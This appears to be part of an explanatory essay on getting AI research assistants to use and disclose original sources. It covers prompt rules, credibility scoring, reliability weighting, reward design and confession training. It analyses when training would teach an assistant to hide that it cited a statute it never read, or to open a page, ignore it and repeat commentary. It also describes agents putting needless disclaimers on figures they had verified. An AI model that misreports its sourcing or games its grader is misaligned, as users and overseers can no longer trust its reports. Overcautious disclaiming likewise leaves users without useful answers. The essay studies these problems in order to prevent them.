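A rule can only help with what the agent finds, and the best agent in Romanov and colleagues' test found only about half of the primary papers. Singha Roy and colleagues found that instructions work better when the model has full pages to read.

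### What an automatic prompt writer came up with

Software can write the rules instead of a developer, as in *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026). One agent, the solver, does a set of tasks, and a second, the grader, scores and criticises its work. A third agent reads the results and alternately revises the solver's prompt and the grader's. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.8, stays the same.

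The rules about sources came from the Finance Agent Benchmark, a set of 126 questions that need long answers with web evidence and citations. Gao and colleagues used 20 questions to develop the prompts, 6 to pick the best version and 100 for the final test. Both prompts started out empty. By the end, the solver's prompt ran to several pages and included these rules:

- List every figure the answer needs before searching, and try to find a primary source for each.
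- Prefer company filings and official disclosures to aggregators and blogs.
- Use a secondary source only if no primary one can be retrieved, and name it in the answer.
- Never cite a page without having retrieved its text.
- Don't claim to have confirmed or verified anything without doing so.
- Don't call a figure unverified if it appears in a page already retrieved.

The last rule is surprising. Presumably an earlier version of the agent had become so careful that it disclaimed figures it had good evidence for.

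The prompt also covers originals the agent can't read. According to the prompt, companies' annual reports on the US securities regulator's site often come back as unreadable code, and the agent should then look for the same figures in the company's earnings release. The release is still the company's own statement, although it may leave out notes that appear in the full report.

Some of these rules may have come from published advice rather than trial and error, because the agent that revised the prompts also had instructions to search the web for current practice before changing anything.

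On the 100 test questions, the solver's score rose from 92.8 to 96.5 out of 100. Two other methods of improving prompts, which kept the grader fixed, reached 94.0 and 94.4. Gao and colleagues also tested the grader on 78 pairs of answers in which the worse answer had more citations, a pattern they call "citation theater". The grader's scores agreed with the benchmark's preference 67.9% of the time before the revisions and 75.0% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%.

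None of this shows that the solver used more primary sources. A language model scored the answers on clarity, groundedness, relevance, structure, citations, depth and recency, but not on whether their sources were originals. The score may not be very sensitive to sourcing at all. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues started the solver with a deliberately bad prompt, with instructions to answer from memory, speculate where evidence was limited and leave out references. It scored 91.1, only 1.7 points below the solver with no instructions. Either the solver largely ignored the bad prompt or the judge barely penalized the resulting answers.

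Someone could test what the source rules contribute by deleting them from the final prompt, rerunning the 100 questions and counting, for each version, how many figures the assistant took from a filing it had opened. The logs needed for this probably exist already.

### A preferred source for each type of finding

Developers can also build the preference for original sources into the system, so that it depends less on the model applying a rule. This is easiest when they know in advance what kinds of claims the assistant will make.

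Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, built an agent that documents what medical researchers achieved after receiving a career grant. They chose a preferred source for each type of finding:

| Finding | Preferred source |
|---|---|
| A grant | The university's own record, or the funder's project page |
| A claim based on a paper | The paper's permanent link |
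| A clinical trial | Its entry on ClinicalTrials.gov |
| A personal profile | The researcher's own page |
| A media mention | The outlet's own coverage |

The agent queries five research databases directly, so for much of its work no explainers compete with the originals. It searches the open web only for things the databases don't hold, such as local news. At the end of each round, a separate check flags weak sources for the agent to fix in the next round.

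In July 2026 the agent produced 507 findings about ten researchers, and two members of staff checked each one against its source. Both kept 81.7%, usually without changes. At least one of them rejected the other 93. The most common reason, in 33 cases, was a weak source, such as a page from a directory of doctors offered as someone's profile. Another eight had no source, and four had a broken or mismatched link.

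So weak sources were still used even though the preference applied at every stage. They made up only 6.5% of all findings, but Arvan and colleagues didn't test a version without the preference, so there is no way to tell how many more weak sources that version would have used.

Accepting only grants that officially listed the researcher as the lead would have caused a different problem. The funder's entry for a grant often leaves the lead investigator's name blank or gives only one of several, so the agent would have missed real contributions to team projects. Arvan and colleagues let the agent include grants that didn't list the researcher as lead and had the staff decide whether to keep them. The staff rejected some because the researcher's role had been minor.

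The agent also has to file a report that marks each part of the record as found, confirmed absent, or searched for without result. A general assistant could report on original sources in a similar way. "I looked for the statute and couldn't open it" is more informative to the user than no mention of the statute, and such disclosures are easier to get if the software requires them than if they are left to the model.

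### Scoring every page

A general research assistant can't rely on a list like Arvan and colleagues' because it doesn't know what it will be asked. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrace*, instead have a model score each page from 1 to 5 on five qualities, adapted from a checklist that librarians teach. Three of them give a credibility score:

credibility = 0.40 × authority + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.25 × purpose

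Primary sources, peer-reviewed work, official publications and recognised experts can all get 5 for authority. "Purpose" is higher for pages that aim to inform and lower for pages that aim to sell. The other two qualities give a score for how useful the content is:

content = 0.30 × currency + 0.70 × relevance

The system averages these scores over the pages it has read on a point and uses them to decide what to do next. If both averages are at least 3.5, it keeps searching in the same kind of source. If the content is good but the credibility is low, it looks for the same information in a better kind of source. It is instructed to prefer primary documents to news, and official sources to secondary ones.

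With invented scores for three pages, the credibility formula gives:

| Page | Authority | Accuracy | Purpose | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful law firm's post | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| A company's page about its own product | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.90 |
| An anonymous blog | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 |

The agent would look for a better source only in the case of the blog. It would accept the law firm's post without looking for the statute, and accept the company's claims about its own product because authority counts for more than purpose.

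Old pages can also pass. A page that scores 1 for currency, meaning its age probably makes it invalid, and 5 for relevance gets a content score of 0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8. An outdated post on California's breach deadline could clear the threshold unless the model detected the error and lowered the post's accuracy score. That weighting may be sensible for general research, but for law, a low currency score alone should probably be enough to exclude a page.

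VeriTrace also relies on sources other than the original in some situations. If a paper is behind a paywall, the agent looks for a substitute such as a press release. If it can't find a more credible source, it accepts the relevant pages it has and goes by how many of them agree, though they may agree only because they copy the same source.

VeriTrace tested this feedback by removing it. Without it, the agent's reports scored about 2 points lower on a scale where 50 means as good as an expert's reference report. The agent also ran 22% more searches, so the feedback seems to have saved effort. But the test removed the whole system for reacting to search results, including content scores and paywall detection, so it can't show the effect of the credibility scores alone.

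The benchmark's main score covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. On a separate measure of citation accuracy, the version of VeriTrace with the best reports scored 73.3%, below at least three of the systems it was compared with. The comparison is rough because those systems ran on different models, but better reports clearly don't always come with more accurate citations.

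VeriTrace's handling of quotations may be more useful for honest sourcing than its scores. The model that reads a page must copy a passage of 200 to 500 characters to support each finding, and the system drops any finding without one. The model that writes the report receives only the passages chosen for the section it is writing, and software deletes citations to anything else. An assistant built this way could not easily cite a statute after reading only a law firm's post about it, because the statute would not be among its passages. It could still misdescribe a passage, and the VeriTrace paper acknowledges that citations can drift from their sources.

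### Weighting sources by their record

Developers can also add a preference for certain types of source when ranking search results. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adjusts the order of retrieved documents by how reliable each type of source is, without changing the model or the search tool. Its test with planted misinformation assumed that labels identified low-credibility documents by type, but on the open web they often don't.

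A reliability weight also has to be large to help a statute. In the invented embedding example, the explainer scored 0.96 for similarity to the user's question and the statute scored 0.52. If reliability weights multiplied these scores, the statute would need more than 1.8 times the explainer's weight to rank first. A weight that large would also raise the ranking of official pages that barely concern the question. Rewriting the query in the statute's vocabulary seems a better fix for a mismatch in wording.

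Someone also has to decide how reliable each source is. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate this by checking sources against each other. Their system puts a set of test questions to every source separately and takes a vote on each answer. A source's estimated reliability *w* is the share of the questions it answered on which it agreed with the winning answer. With *N* sources, its weight in the next vote is

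*v* = *Nw* − 1

and the system repeats the vote and the estimate until the weights settle.

In one of their examples, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* came back. Of six simulated sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one correctly gave November 2017. A simple vote would pick 2018. But the system had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the right one at 0.89. The formula converts these estimates to weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so 2017 wins with 4.34 against a combined 1.48 for 2018.

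In a harsher test with nine simulated sources, each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Simple voting got much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while the weighted version continued to perform well. Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on claims by two politicians and an account on X that shares breaking news. It estimated their reliability at 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% from fact-checks.

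The method treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so it shares the weakness that Dong and colleagues saw in their simulations of websites that copy. Suppose five sites answer ten test questions. Three copy each other and share the same four wrong answers, while the other two get every question right. All sites count equally in the first vote, so the copies win every disagreement by three to two. They agree with the winning answer on all ten questions and get a reliability of 1. The careful sites agree on only six and get 0.6. Each copy then has a weight of 4 and each careful site a weight of 2, so the copies win the next round of disagreements by 12 to 4. The estimated reliabilities are the reverse of the true ones, and repeating the process won't correct them.

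Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, which have few other sources to check against. Many legal topics have this problem. A score for a whole site also doesn't show which of a law firm's posts are out of date.

Their results are a reason not to choose sites by reputation alone. With 1,000 simulated sources, the system was right 76.8% of the time when it used the four most reliable sources that had something relevant to the question, but only 68.9% of the time when it used the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance.

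### Training on credibility

Training can change how a model uses good and bad sources once it has them. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) introduced training data that taught models to consider documents' credibility when answering. The trained model did significantly better than other models that used retrieved documents, and it continued to perform well as the amount of flawed material increased. Fine-tuning can also protect a preference the model already has. Schuster and colleagues used it this way to make a small model less affected by repetition.

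More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever received a high reward. The obvious reward for a search agent is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The answer is easy to check, but an agent that guesses correctly from a snippet gets the same reward as one that finds and reads the original.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) deals with this by adding a reward based on a rubric, a list of specific things that a grader checks. The rubric covers whether the reasoning is comprehensive, the facts have support and the pieces of evidence connect. Only attempts with the right final answer can earn the extra reward. The agents trained on questions with short answers, but they also did well on open-ended research tasks.

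Giving the extra reward only when the final answer is correct stops an agent from earning points for well-cited wrong answers, but it requires an accurate answer key. If the key still had California's old standard, an agent that found, read and properly cited the new statute would earn nothing.

A reward for citations usually means a reward for support. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the reward is

*R* = 0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *S*

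where *F* measures the content of the citations and *S* their structure. As part of *F*, a language model reads a statement and an excerpt from the cited page and judges whether the excerpt supports the statement. The judge's instructions don't ask what kind of page it is. A law firm's post that gives the 30 days supports the claim as well as section 1798.82 does, so both would earn full marks. An agent trained this way should learn to cite pages that support what it writes, which would be a big improvement on many current assistants, but it has no reason to go on to the statute.

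*SOAR* (2026) comes closer to rewarding disclosure. The agent declares the source of its evidence along with its answer, and part of its reward depends on whether the declaration matches the evidence. A developer could check a statement such as "I took this from the statute" the same way, by comparing it with the text in the agent's context.

To reward the use of originals, a grader would also have to judge whether the source suits the claim. Zhao and colleagues, a different team from VeriTrace's, built a reward model that makes nearly as complicated a judgment. It answers six layers of questions about an agent's whole search, including whether the sources are independent and how the agent handled conflicts between them. Ordinary runs contain few of the harder situations, so the team rewrote answers based on real retrieved documents to produce 1,160 examples of these. The model got 83.9%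 of the examples exactly right.

A grader might do worse in practice. An example got into the collection only if other strong models independently reached the same verdict at every step and human experts then approved it, so the remaining cases are probably clearer than those a grader would meet during training.

### When does admitting it pay?

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to say so when it has relied on commentary, and trains it with these assumed rewards. An answer that admits relying on a law firm's post gets 0.6, because it is honest but less useful than one based on the statute. An answer that cites the statute without having read it gets 1 if the grader doesn't notice and −1 if it does. If the grader catches a share *p* of such answers, concealment earns on average

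(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

Admission scores higher than concealment only if 0.6 is more than 1 − 2*p*, so the grader must catch more than 20% of concealment. If it catches 10%, concealment scores 0.8 on average, and training will teach the assistant to hide what it did. If it catches 30%, concealment averages 0.4, and training will teach the assistant to admit what it did.

More generally, if admission earns *a* and getting caught costs *c*, the grader has to catch more than

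(1 − *a*) / (1 + *c*)

If a caught answer gets 0 instead of −1, the threshold doubles to 40%. Raising the reward for admission to 0.9 and keeping the penalty at 1 lowers the threshold to 5%, but it also weakens the reason to read the statute. Developers often penalize an agent for long searches. If finding and reading the statute reduces the reward by 0.2, the assistant earns 0.8 for doing so, which is more than an admission worth 0.6 but less than one worth 0.9. With the higher reward, the assistant would admit that it had not read the originals, but it would hardly ever read them.

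An overly suspicious grader also causes problems. If the assistant truthfully says it has read the statute, and the grader wrongly accuses it with probability *f*, its average reward is 1 − 2*f*. When *f* is above 20%, the assistant gets a higher reward by pretending that it relied on commentary, assuming the grader accepts that, which can lead it to put a disclaimer on every answer.

With the software's log, a grader can catch nearly every false claim to have opened section 1798.82 while rarely making a false accusation. But an agent could still learn to open the page, ignore it and repeat the law firm's post. To discourage this, the grader could ask for a detail, such as an exception, that appears in the statute but not in the post.

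### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried a different method that rewards honesty separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents it as an early proof of concept that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports on request, after its ordinary answer.

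The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from misbehaving.

In the statute example, suppose an honest confession scores 1, a dishonest one scores 0, and the grader always accepts a true admission. The model then scores 1 for admitting that it never read the statute and an average of 1 − *p* for denying it, where *p* is the chance that the grader catches the lie. Admitting it scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. The 20% threshold disappears because the model no longer loses any reward by being honest.

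But confession training gives the model no reason to read a statute before citing it, or to admit in the answer that it hasn't, because the answer earns full marks either way. The user benefits only if the product requests a confession and displays it. A developer could automate this, or use confessions to measure how often the assistant skips originals and then change its instructions.

OpenAI trained the model to report broken rules and shortcuts in general, not poor sourcing in particular. If nobody has told an assistant to read the original, stopping at a law firm's post isn't obviously either of these. The method would therefore probably work best with explicit rules like the ones in DUET's prompt, which give the model something definite to report. It also depends on the model's ability to identify what it did. A model can report that it never opened a page, but it may not be able to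 tell reliably whether a sentence came from that page or from its training.

### What it costs

Looking for originals usually takes more work. Anthropic found that agents used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Arvan and colleagues' agent took in about 1.5 million tokens for a typical researcher. This was well worth it because it replaced an estimated 15 hours of manual work with about 14 minutes of review for each staff member. Few people asking a chatbot a question would wait or pay for that much searching.

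Sometimes there is no original to find. Anthropic's early agents kept searching the web for sources that didn't exist, and a firm rule to use primary sources could make that worse. An assistant needs to know when to stop looking and say what it relied on instead. VeriTrace's rule is that one successful check in a better kind of source is enough. That seems about right for most claims, although a legal deadline might need more checking.

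Using originals also gives the model more chances to misread them. The legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 often found the right case but misstated it. Current models read much more accurately, but a system that steers an assistant to the statute should still let it check its reading against a recent commentary.

Rewards for using official sites could also teach an agent to trust a page because of its web address, much as Song and colleagues' models learned to favour a shop. It might then prefer an agency's old summary to a correct copy of the act on a private site. To prevent this, the training examples should include outdated official pages and originals on obscure sites.

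Rewarding individual steps can have side effects even when the steps are good. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared three ways of rewarding an agent's steps with a reward for the outcome alone, using three models. Step rewards sometimes overcorrected, improving one aspect of the search but worsening another. For example, an agent rewarded for each official page it opens might open more than it needs and neglect to search for later changes. Rewarding the agent for basing its finished answer on a suitable source seems safer than rewarding every visit to one.

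Empty disclaimers may be the hardest problem to notice, because an assistant that adds "please check the original" to every answer looks careful even though the user learns nothing from the disclaimer. A developer should therefore measure both how often the assistant fails to disclose that it relied on commentary and how often it adds a disclaimer about something it had read in the original.
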